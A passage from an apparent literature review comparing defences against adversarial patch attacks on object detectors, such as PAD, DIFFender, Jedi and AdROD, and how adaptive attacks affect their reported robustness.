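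PAD's resistance is less reassuring than it appears because the team could not compute gradients through its large segmentation model and instead trained patches to blend in with their surroundings. A good approximation of the gradient, like the one used to defeat JPEG compression, might make the attack much more effective. DIFFender's strength comes from randomness in its image generator, which attackers could try to average over, as EOT does with rotations.

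The paper's explanation for Jedi is that effective patches generally have high entropy, so an attacker who removes it also weakens the patch. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence for self-driving cars, casts some doubt on this. It found that both Jedi and LGS became less robust against the smooth version of SysAdv, the stop-sign attack by Wang and colleagues. At least on stop signs, a patch can apparently be smooth enough to make Jedi less effective and still work.

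*AdROD* also reports that ObjectSeeker is less effective when the patch overlaps its target, as ObjectSeeker's certified recall would suggest, and that JPEG compression doesn't stop conspicuous patches. The paper's own defence has two versions. The first looks for places where the detector's predictions are uncertain, and the second looks for suspicious changes between video frames, which located patches more precisely. To attack the first version, the team trained patches to make an ensemble of substitute models agree on objectness, because that version uses disagreement as its signal.

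*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combines adversarial training with a step that splits the image into coarser and finer detail. It treats the strongest adaptive attack as the worst case and reports fixed attacks separately. With this defence, Faster R-CNN kept an average precision of at least 89.62% against a set of natural-looking patches. The adaptive tests are a better guide to the defence's strength, because those patches were fixed in advance and natural-looking patches did relatively little damage to undefended detectors in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues.
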